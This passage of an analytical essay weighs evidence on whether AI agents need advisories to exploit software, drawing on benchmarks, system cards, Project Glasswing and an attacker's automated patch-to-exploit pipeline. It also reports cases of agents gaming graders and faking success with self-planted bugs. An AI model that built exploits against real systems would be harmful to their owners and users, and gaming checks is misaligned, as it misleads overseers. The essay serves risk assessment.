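A sceptic can fairly call all of this learning. It happened during training, which is where the sceptical argument says new skills come from, and it suggests that some dangerous abilities do require a new skill. The patches were public and Opus 4.5 could read them, yet it built no exploits. (The tests gave the models facts about particular flaws rather than lessons in exploit-writing, so a different text might have helped it more.)

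The reply is that new training arrives quickly. The best reported CyberGym score for a single model rose from 17.9% to 83.1% in ten months. Only a month before it described Mythos Preview's abilities, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many machines stay unpatched for longer than it takes a developer to release a better model.

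The assumption that a released model no longer changes is also weaker when its weights are open, because anyone with enough computing power and suitable examples can train it further.

Skill and information raise different problems for anyone trying to control the risk. A new skill usually arrives with a new model, which the developer can test before deciding whether to release it. Nobody can screen new information in the same way, because thousands of outside organisations publish advisories and patches on their own schedules. Each new model can also use everything already published. Given the same documents about the 21 Windows flaws, Opus 4.8 gained control of none of the machines, while Mythos Preview gained control through eight of the flaws.

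## When agents find the flaw without being told

Mythos Preview built its exploits from published patches. An agent that can find a flaw by itself doesn't need a patch, advisory or other text about it. The GPT-4 agent of 2024 could rarely find flaws by itself, but by late 2026 the strongest models were finding and exploiting unpublished flaws in browsers and operating systems. A description that the GPT-4 agent needed may therefore be helpful but unnecessary for a stronger agent.

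### A simple model of the search

Suppose an agent attacking a website has H equally likely guesses about where the flaw is and what type it is. With 20 pages and three types of attack, for example, H is 60. The agent has time to test b guesses per run, and if it tests the right one, it exploits the flaw with probability q. Its chance of success in one run is roughly:

q × min(1, b/H)

The second factor is the smaller of 1 and b/H, since the agent can't do better than test every guess. An advisory that identifies the flaw sets H to 1, which raises the chance of success to q.

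In the table, q is 0.4, the GPT-4 agent's success rate per attempt when it had descriptions. H is 60, an illustrative value.

| Guesses tested per run (b) | Success without the advisory | Success with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3% | 40% | 12 |
| 15 | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 30 | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| 60 | 40% | 40% | 1 |

The agent's skill at exploiting flaws is the same in every row. The advisory looks indispensable when the agent gets five guesses per run, but it doesn't raise the success rate when the agent gets 60. It still saves work, because an agent testing guesses in random order needs about 30 on average to reach the right one. That saving shrinks towards zero as each guess takes less work.

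Retrying helps only if the agent tries something different. An agent that has five runs and tests five new guesses in each covers 25 of the 60 and succeeds about 17% of the time. If it tests the same five guesses in every run, the probability that they include the right one is 5/60. If they do, the agent has a 92% chance of exploiting the flaw at least once, so its overall success rate is only 7.7%. The real GPT-4 agent scored 7%. The match means little, because H and b are invented, but the agent did tend to stay with one type of attack.

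*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that simply repeating attempts is a poor way to search. The paper tests four open models on CVE-Bench's 40 web flaws, with and without descriptions. It also introduces a system that diagnoses each failed run and rewrites the agent's instructions, notes and handling of tool output before the next run. The table averages the results over the four models.

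| | One run | 16 runs of the same agent | Up to 16 runs with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a description | 14.9% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| With a description | 18.9% | 30.6% | 37.5% |

Fifteen extra runs added almost 12 percentage points when the agents had a description of the flaw but only two when they didn't, presumably because agents with a description spent each retry on the right flaw. When agents without descriptions could revise their approach, they did as well as agents that had descriptions but couldn't revise. The comparison is not quite equal because revising uses some extra computing, but the models' weights were the same throughout.

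### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the right guess is on the agent's list. If the flaw is at a web address that no page links to, or an attack needs a number the agent can't see, testing every guess won't help. An advisory that supplies such a detail is still useful no matter how easily the agent can test guesses.

Some guesses are more likely to be correct than others. An experienced researcher starts with the parts of a program that most often go wrong, and an agent that does the same needs fewer guesses than H suggests. The agent must also recognise that a guess is correct even if its first attack fails, or it will move on too soon.

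The formula also uses the same q with and without the advisory. If the advisory helps with the attack itself, or saves context that a long search would use up, it would still help an agent that had tested every guess. Finally, the formula covers only one flaw and ignores any easier ones.

### A team of agents without descriptions

In their June 2024 follow-up, Fang and colleagues tested whether better search could replace descriptions of the flaws. They again used GPT-4, on 14 web flaws that the agents could not look up online.

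The researchers divided the work among several agents. A planner explored the website and decided which attacks to try on which pages. A manager then chose among six specialists, most of them devoted to one type of attack, and used the results of earlier runs to improve the instructions for later ones. A specialist that reached a dead end could stop, whereas a single agent had to abandon its plan and start another in the same crowded context.

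The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, twice the share that a single agent exploited without descriptions. With descriptions, the single agent exploited about 1.8 times as many as the team. Rounded to whole flaws, the team exploited six, the single agent without descriptions three, and the single agent with descriptions 11. The team succeeded in 18% of individual attempts, 4.3 times the rate of the single agent without descriptions.

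The extra searching was cheap. A team run cost $4.39, compared with $3.52 for a run of the single agent in the original experiment. Each successful exploit cost $24.40 for the team and $8.80 for the original agent with descriptions, so at 2024 prices a description saved an attacker about $16 per exploit. This figure is rough because the two experiments used different flaws.

Six flaws against three is a small difference, and the agents had some help even without descriptions. The researchers adapted the instructions for each flaw to include necessary information such as a user account. They also gave the team specialists in three types of attack that account for nine of the 14 flaws. These types are very common, though, so an attacker would probably have chosen them too.

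Some failures involved details that an agent can't simply guess. One flaw was on a page that was hard to reach and had no visible input fields. Another, in a ticketing program called alf.io, was at an address that appeared neither on the website nor in the public documentation, and the team never found it. But alf.io is open-source, so an agent that could read its code might have found the address. The amount of information an agent can get only from an advisory depends on what else it can read.

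### General documents still helped

The team's only other source of information was a few documents that each specialist received about its type of attack. The researchers wrote that they chose documents relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand", but their list contains only general works, such as introductions to cross-site scripting and a book on web hacking. None appears to concern any of the 14 flaws.

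To see which parts of the system mattered, Fang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Part removed | Drop in success per attempt | Drop in flaws exploited within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The documents | 2.1-fold | 20% |
| The specialists, replaced by one general agent | 2.1-fold | 50% |
| The planning structure, with specialists called at random | 13-fold | 6-fold |

Organising the search mattered most. The full team of agents exploited six flaws, but without the planning structure it probably exploited only one. Without the documents, it succeeded much less often but probably still exploited five, so the documents seem to have improved the agents' reliability more than the range of flaws they could exploit.

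The documents did not help every model in the same way. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, the score fell from 42% to 36%. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the website, and many of its requests went to pages that didn't exist. The researchers blamed this for most of the drop, though the difference was only one flaw.

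### Web flaws in 2026

In 2025, the best agent on CVE-Bench exploited 13% of the flaws within five attempts without descriptions. In early 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that the model averaged 90% on single attempts, up from 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Neither model had a description or the websites' source code, so adding a description could raise GPT-5.3-Codex's score by at most ten percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3-Codex. By September, OpenAI had dropped the benchmark because it had become too easy (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

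The 90% score is probably too high. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks and used version 1.0, whose grader passed some failed attacks. But the known errors affect at most 14 tasks, and even if every pass on those was false, the model would still have exploited about half of the 34. OpenAI's experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward, so the score doesn't show how the model would do against better-protected software. The open models that Fan and colleagues tested on a corrected version scored only about 15% per run, so this ability was far from universal among models of the period.

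Two other exercises in the GPT-5.3-Codex card show a stronger model doing without information that had seemed necessary. In one, the model had to take over a server by working out how a modified program ran on it. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses needed for the attack, but GPT-5.3-Codex worked out the addresses itself. The other exercise relied on a vulnerability published in 2025, so it was originally meant to include web access. GPT-5.3-Codex found the flaw without web access by probing the service. However, the next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, failed this exercise in all 16 attempts.

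### Paying for more search

Under the search model, an agent told nothing about the flaw should do better with a larger budget, up to some ceiling. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested this on C and C++ programs with a median of about 613,000 lines of code. The agent receives the code and the means to run it, but no description, patch or crash trace. It must find a flaw, produce an input that crashes the program, and write a repair that stops the crash without breaking anything else. The table shows how often agents completed all three steps on 615 tasks, with a 90-minute limit on each task.

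| Budget per task | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| $2 | 2.0% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| No limit | 34.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

Opus 4.5 did badly on small budgets partly because it was expensive to run, but its score was still rising when the budget limit was removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.4% at $5 and only 10.6% at $10, so the budget was not limiting its score.

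Shi and colleagues also ran an easier version in which the agent starts with an input that triggers the listed flaw and a log of the crash, and only has to write the repair. Comparing the two versions shows how much this information helped each model. The last two models in the table were tested on a larger set of 920 tasks.

| Model ($10 limit) | Repaired the listed flaw, given the crash | Found and repaired any flaw, told nothing | Found and repaired the listed flaw, told nothing |
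|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

If exploiting any flaw counts as success, Opus 4.5 succeeded more than four times as often with the information as without it, but GPT-5.4 only 1.3 times as often. If only the listed flaw counts, GPT-5.4 succeeded almost four times as often with the information. The programs contain many flaws, and an agent usually finds another one before the listed one. As on CVE-Bench, an advisory therefore matters much less to an attacker who will accept any flaw.

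These tasks end in a repair and require only a crash, so they measure how well agents find flaws but not how well they exploit them. Shi and colleagues also describe successful agents starting from "the vulnerability description", which is puzzling because the harder version is supposed to withhold it. If some of the runs did include descriptions, the scores reported for agents working without them are too high.

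### Flaws that nobody had published

Benchmarks built from old flaws have another weakness. A model's training data may describe those flaws, so an agent may be able to draw on an advisory that isn't in its context. OpenAI saw this happen with GPT-6 Astra when testers gave it the description and patch for one flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model failed to build a working exploit for that flaw, but it then recalled a different published flaw from its training and used that one to run its own code.

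Memory can't explain how agents find flaws that were new to everyone. In 2025, some inputs that agents produced for CyberGym crashed even the current versions of programs, and Wang and colleagues traced the crashes to unreported flaws. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes other finds from that year. The researcher Sean Heelan used o3 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, with about one real flaw for every 50 false reports. Finalists in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built systems that detected 86% of the flaws planted in test programs, up from 37% a year earlier.

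A later method closely resembles the search model. According to the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wrote a short script that runs Claude once for every file in a program and asks it to look for flaws starting there. A second run checks each report. Changing the starting file forces the model to try different guesses, which repeating the same run does not. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 serious flaws that it could confirm, and nearly all the reports that passed the second check were real. The median program in CyberGym-E2E has 1,811 files, so at a dollar per run, one run per file would cost about $1,800.

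In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and researchers access to Mythos Preview so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. At the launch, Anthropic said that a few weeks of searching had turned up thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the slowest part of the work was now checking, reporting and fixing them.

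Most of these counts are unconfirmed. In *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, Cimpanu (2026) reported 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects, of which 6,202 were rated or suspected to be high or critical in severity. People had confirmed just over 1,500 of these serious flaws by then. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The security company VulnCheck later estimated that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to the software's maintainers.

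By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. Maintainers have little reason to patch a flaw that isn't real, so even the 629 patched flaws alone would show that agents can find unpublished flaws in large numbers.

### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Once an agent can test most of the plausible guesses, its success depends mainly on q. OpenAI saw this when it had GPT-5.5 search well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time. The model found promising crashes but never built a complete exploit. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle had shifted from searching widely enough to judging which crashes were worth pursuing and turning them into something an attacker could control. Similarly, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026)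 were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

GPT-6 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in at least two targets. OpenAI's experts gave it standard tools and the source code of a browser and an operating system's kernel, but barred themselves from suggesting ideas. The model had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself. It took 29 hours to find flaws in the browser and build an attack that escaped the browser's protections. The browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual defences, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In the operating system, it found a flaw and used it to gain full control within 12 hours.

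Astra's search was very different from the GPT-4 agent's, which took about 21 actions per attempt and cost a few dollars. Astra could read the source code and the web, but no advisory for these flaws existed.

Irregular tested Astra without internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In a set of challenges on real systems, Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the seven in the top category.

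### What the 2024 gap measured

The gap between 87% and 7% mostly reflected how well one agent searched. The clearest evidence is the team experiment, because the team also used GPT-4 and still did twice as well as the single agent without descriptions, for slightly more money per run. Later models closed more of the gap, but they were better overall, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from searching alone.

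This supports the original interpretation of the experiment, that the descriptions mainly supplied facts. If GPT-4 had needed the descriptions to learn how to attack websites, reorganising its search should not have helped so much. The team's agents found some of the missing facts themselves, and their existing skill was then enough. The general documents complicate this, since they may have taught the agents something about method.

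Another problem for the sceptic is that Opus 4.5, with the same weights and instructions, went from 0.4% to 34.1% on CyberGym-E2E when its operator spent more. A released model can therefore become more dangerous without further training or a new document, if its operator has a larger budget or the price of running it falls.

The later results undercut the idea that restricting information would control the danger. In Mackie's terms, the description was a necessary part of one route to an exploit, and agents now have other routes. Delaying an advisory protects users from attackers whose agents are bad at finding flaws, but it protects them much less from an attacker with a model like Astra.

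Advisories still help attackers. They make attacks cheaper and can help an agent find flaws that they don't describe. OpenAI reports that a researcher was using one of its Codex models to reproduce a published flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites, when the model came across unexpected behaviour that led to the discovery of new flaws. The strongest models also lead to more advisories. By November, the flaws in Anthropic's public list had received 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, which weaker agents can also read.

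## Whether text can supply a skill the model lacks

The advisories helped an agent that could already attack software. A sceptic could still argue that text can only fill gaps in a skill the model already has. Testing this requires a task the model can't do beforehand and a text that explains how to do it. Most of the experiments that come close to this are outside security.

### Recalling, combining, following and acquiring

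A model that succeeds only when it has a text may have used the text in quite different ways.

| What the model did | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Recalled a skill from training | A hint that leaves out the method is enough |
| Combined skills it already had | It can do each step separately, but has not put them together before |
| Followed a written procedure | It succeeds with the instructions in its context and fails once they are gone |
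| Acquired a lasting skill | It still succeeds in a new session without the instructions |

These overlap. A cook who follows a recipe is also combining skills she already has.

Strictly speaking, a model with fixed weights θ can't acquire a lasting skill, because its chance of success in context c, s(θ, c), returns to s(θ, c₀) when the context is reset to c₀. But an operator can save notes n and add them to every later context. How much of the skill lasts in practice depends on how close s(θ, c₀ + n) comes to the model's chance of success with the whole experience still in context.

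Models are trained on so much text that a document which seems to give a model new knowledge may only trigger recall of its training data. Recall is the hardest explanation to rule out, so researchers looked for a skill that the internet barely covers.

### A language learned from one book

Kalamang is a recently documented language with almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used it to build a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. The model gets a grammar book, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences with English translations, and must then translate new sentences. They concluded that language models could learn to translate Kalamang from these materials, which would mean that text had supplied a skill missing from training.

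In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the book was responsible. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and word pairs separately from its grammatical explanations. They scored the model's translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the letters and words matched those of a correct translation.

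| Material in the context | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the explanations didn't improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues presented the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each.

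The explanations on their own raised the scores by 12 to 15 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute this gain to the Kalamang words in the explanations rather than to the model learning grammar. Across all their tests, the score closely followed the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the context. The word list alone produced more than two thirds of the improvement that the whole book did. The analysis can't rule out a small contribution from the grammar in the explanations, but there is no sign of a large one.

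They also tried two tasks that depend more directly on grammar: telling a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, and labelling the grammatical parts of a sentence. The examples again beat the explanations by a wide margin. The best results came from combining the examples with a long standardised list of the language's features, such as its word order. On the labelling task, though, the combination scored only slightly higher than the examples alone, 46.1% against 45.4%, on only 97 sentences.

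In the Kalamang result, the model mostly combined vocabulary from the book with a general ability to translate that it already had. That makes the result much more like the advisory case than it first appeared, and the sceptic can fairly count it as a failure to learn a skill from an explanation. But I would not put much weight on it for current models, because Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, the translation test had only 100 sentences, and the book was written for linguists rather than learners.

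Changing the weights did produce a lasting skill. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences for about an hour on one graphics card. With nothing in its context, the model then scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its context. It did worse into English, at 28.6. *SIEVE* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test a way of moving a text's content into a model's weights, which may blur the distinction between reading and training that the sceptic's argument depends on.

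### Instructions written by experts

Skill files are a better test than a grammar book of whether a model can follow a procedure, because a grammar book describes a language but doesn't give instructions for translating it. A skill file is a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples, that an agent can open while it works.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skill files written by experts. The files had to cover a whole class of problems and could not contain the answer to the task. With the files, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved.

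On one network intrusion detection task, agents never succeeded without the file and succeeded 81.5% of the time with it. The files helped most in natural science (29 percentage points) and least in mathematics (10) and software engineering (12). Li and colleagues think this is because training already covers programming procedures well but includes fewer procedures from specialised laboratories.

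The average gain is probably higher than the gain on a typical task, because the team rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. When Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found that the useful files often contained a ready-made script, named the right data source, or specified the exact format that the grader would check. Some of the gain therefore came from scripts that did part of the job and from facts such as the file format, rather than from models following instructions. The team also had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length.

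Even so, the files could make up for a model's lower skill. MiniMax M2.7 succeeded on 34.9% of attempts with them, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them. This result qualifies the suggestion from the Firefox and Windows tests that only a new model can supply a missing skill. But the model's existing skill still mattered. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only four percentage points from the files, while GLM 5.1 reached 58.4% with them.

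Security tasks gained 19 points, though there were only seven of them. The security tasks that Li and colleagues name are defensive, such as detecting intrusions or repairing a flaw, so the figure can't be applied to building exploits.

Short and medium-length files added about 20 points, while the longest added less than one, although only five tasks had files that long. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files made the agent do worse, typically by steering it towards a complicated method when a simpler one would have worked.

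### Instructions that models wrote themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could write the skill files. In one session, a model looked at the task and, without solving it, wrote a skill file. In a fresh session, the model then attempted the task with only that file.

| Agent | No file | File written by the model | File written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
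| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did worse with files they had written themselves than with none, but the experiment is too messy to show that a model can't write down a skill it lacks. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the team examined, the agent never opened the file. An unopened file can't supply a skill, but it shouldn't lower the score by 11 points either. Writing the files also took no time away from the task, because those two agents' files had been prepared in advance. Much of the drop remains unexplained.

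When agents did use the files, mistakes could pass from one session to the next. In one file, an agent had insisted that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agent in the next session accepted this and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the grader to accept that reading too, so this example is less clear than it looks. The best result for a self-written file came from something close to cheating, because the agent in the first session had worked out which items the grader would check and listed them.

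Newer methods revise skill files automatically. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing its results on SkillsBench with those of two earlier methods, because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions.

### A written procedure for test exploits

The clearest case in security of a model following a human procedure is the system Weiss and Khayet describe in *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* (2025). It took a public advisory and the matching patch and produced a test exploit. Weiss and Khayet divided the work into stages and wrote the instructions for each stage themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 worked best, and they used it without any further training.

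The system had produced ten working exploits by the time of publication. Each took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about a dollar. The targets were small applications that the system had written around a vulnerable open-source package, so the exploits had not been tested against a real product with its own defences.

In early versions, the model sometimes put a new bug into the test application and exploited that one, producing a false success. Weiss and Khayet therefore also ran each exploit against the repaired package and discarded any that still worked.

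Here the advisory supplied facts about one flaw, while the written procedure stayed the same from flaw to flaw and kept the model from losing track of what it was doing. The model lacked that skill, according to the authors, who found that a single agent given the whole job confused the application with the exploit. But they don't report how many flaws they tried, or how often the model succeeded without their procedure, so it's unclear how much the procedure added. The general documents that Fang and colleagues gave their team of agents are better evidence of how much such text can add, since removing them halved the success rate per attempt.

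### Games without instructions

In most of these experiments a person wrote the text. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can work out a procedure for itself. The model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games without being told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's aim as measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills through exploration. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed.

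Leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 97% within a few months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring of 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models still did poorly, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82% in October. As with advisories, a model without enough background skill gains little from the same experience.

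ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, one of the strong models, kept notes in a shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. In a separate test that let it write programs, it tackled a maze game by building a tool for finding routes, then one for fighting guards, then one for predicting patrols.

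Byrnes and his commenter disagree about whether a model can build on its own written insights. Astra plainly did, at least for insights of this kind. But the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and they rely only on basic concepts that people bring to any new situation, so learning their rules is very different from learning linear algebra from scratch.

Practice may also explain part of the rise. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that developers' training data had come to target earlier ARC puzzles. If developers also trained their 2026 models on similar games, the models already had the skill of exploring games and only had to discover the particular rules, which would be combining existing skills rather than creating a new one.

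### What disappears with the context

ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much a model's performance drops when it loses earlier context. ARC Prize ran Astra with the same weights in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carried forward only the notes it selected. In the other, it kept its earlier reasoning, and software condensed the conversation when it grew too long.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
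|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The notes preserved a little under two thirds of the score at maximum effort and less than a fifth at low effort. A model presumably writes better notes at higher effort, though the result with no reasoning doesn't fit that pattern.

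OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could see what it had done but not why, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced one-sixth as much output.

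OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure. But ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that weren't built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

These tests cover memory within a single game. They don't show whether notes from one game would help with the next, which is closer to what people mean by a lasting skill.

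### Notes from failed attacks

CyberEvolver, which revises an agent after each failed run, is closer to Patel's saxophone lesson, in which each student gets notes on the previous student's mistakes. It scores how far each run got, writes several revised versions of the agent and continues with the most promising ones. A revision can change the general strategy, the rules for using the terminal, how the agent filters what it sees, or a library of skill notes.

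Besides the web flaws of CVE-Bench, Fan and colleagues used 200 hacking challenges from student competitions (NYU CTF) and 33 exercises in breaking into practice systems (AutoPenBench). The revised agents solved 13.6 percentage points more targets than 16 runs of the original agent, averaged over all the tests and four open models. On one web challenge, which only 4.1% of 1,096 competing teams had solved, the original agent used up its budget on a dead end. A version three revisions later solved it in 18 steps.

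The agents improved by using written notes, although saxophone students would not. The text in those notes could come only from the model's weights and the target's responses. The attack techniques were already well known, so diagnosis most likely helped the model recall a technique it had failed to think of and combine it with what it had learned about the target. Fan and colleagues describe this as acquiring a capability for a specific target, which is reasonable if a capability means being able to do something one couldn't do before.

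The researchers also compared CyberEvolver with ACE, a method in which the model revises a written playbook. The results for Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the four models, show the effect of written notes alone.

| Method | NYU CTF | AutoPenBench | CVE-Bench without descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, 4 runs | 38.6% | 60.3% | 19.8% |
| One playbook shared by all targets, 4 runs | 34.4% | 45.5% | 20.0% |
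| Original agent, 16 runs | 39.6% | 60.6% | 20.0% |
| Separate playbook for each target, 16 runs | 43.2% | 54.5% | 27.5% |
| CyberEvolver, up to 16 runs | 54.7% | 72.7% | 37.5% |

A playbook about one target helped on two of the three tests, while a playbook shared by all targets helped on none and considerably lowered performance on AutoPenBench. Among the other three models, the shared playbook helped DeepSeek-V3.1 and MiniMax-M2.5 a little on NYU CTF and Qwen3-235B a lot on AutoPenBench, but elsewhere it made almost no difference or lowered performance. CyberEvolver's advantage over the separate playbooks can't be credited to better notes alone, because CyberEvolver also rewrites parts of the agent's software and tries several versions side by side.

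The shared playbook, the closest thing in these experiments to a lasting skill, mostly failed. Fan and colleagues did not test whether CyberEvolver's own revisions carry over between targets. A narrower version of Patel's complaint therefore still holds. These agents improved at the task they were working on, but there is little evidence that they became better at hacking in general.

That is less reassuring about danger than about jobs, because the agent doesn't have to write the notes itself. Its operator can supply files written by experts, which helped every agent in SkillsBench.

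## Attacks that start from published fixes and advisories

Attackers were studying patches to find flaws long before language models could. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues automated the work. Many patches add a check that rejects malformed input, and their system handled only flaws fixed this way. It compared a program before and after a patch, located the new check and calculated an input that would fail it. In the unpatched program, that input often triggers the flaw. The system produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, typically within minutes, although not all the exploits gave an attacker control of the machine.

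Publication also led to more attacks. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012) searched antivirus records from 11 million Windows computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to about 100,000.

The laboratory experiments therefore didn't reveal a new kind of danger in advisories. AI could still change how quickly attackers can use an advisory, how much it costs them and how much skill they need.

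### What faster and cheaper exploits change

If attackers need *t* days after publication to build an exploit and a machine receives the patch after *p* days, the machine is exposed for *p* − *t* days, or not at all if the patch arrives first. In the table, machines receive the patch on day 3, on day 11 (when Windows Autopatch forces a restart) or on day 43 (the median time to a full fix in Verizon's figures). The slow attacker's 14 days is an illustrative figure.

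| Machine patched on | Days exposed if the exploit takes 14 days | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Day 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Day 43 | 29 | 42 |

Organisations that patch slowly were already exposed for a month. Those that patch within a week or two lose protection they used to have.

PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, argues that a patch used to give defenders time because someone had to spend hours reading code to work out what it fixed. Now, it says, an attacker can find the relevant change in minutes, have a model explain it in seconds, and lose little time if the explanation is wrong. Flaws that did not justify hours of expert work may therefore become worth attacking. If the time required was what held attackers back, they should now be exploiting a larger share of published flaws.

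### A framework on an attacker's server

In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported finding an attacker's system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. This system is the closest match to the laboratory setting. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), it connects to several language models, some commercial and some running locally, and continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets.

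The operator doesn't need to train anything, because each new patch gives the same models material for another attack. This mechanism is missing from the sceptical argument. But the discovery doesn't show how often the exploits work. The server also held stolen data, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing back doors, so the thefts may not have involved an AI-written exploit.

The same report covers two flaws in PaperCut, a print management product. Attackers were exploiting them in late August, before disclosure. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and the monitoring company GreyNoise believes the attackers had used language models to build their exploits. In one case, they gained administrator rights over an organisation's whole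 network within minutes of getting in. The PaperCut campaign is weaker evidence about attackers' methods than exploit_agent, because GreyNoise inferred the use of AI, whereas Google found the system itself.

Google thinks attackers may find it easier to point AI tools at patched flaws than to search for unknown ones. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports an earlier version of this view, from September. Google had counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month). It attributed the rise to rapid attacks using high-risk exploits rather than to a surge in zero-days. One example was a flaw that an AI research agent had discovered in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven.

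### Probes ten minutes after a fix

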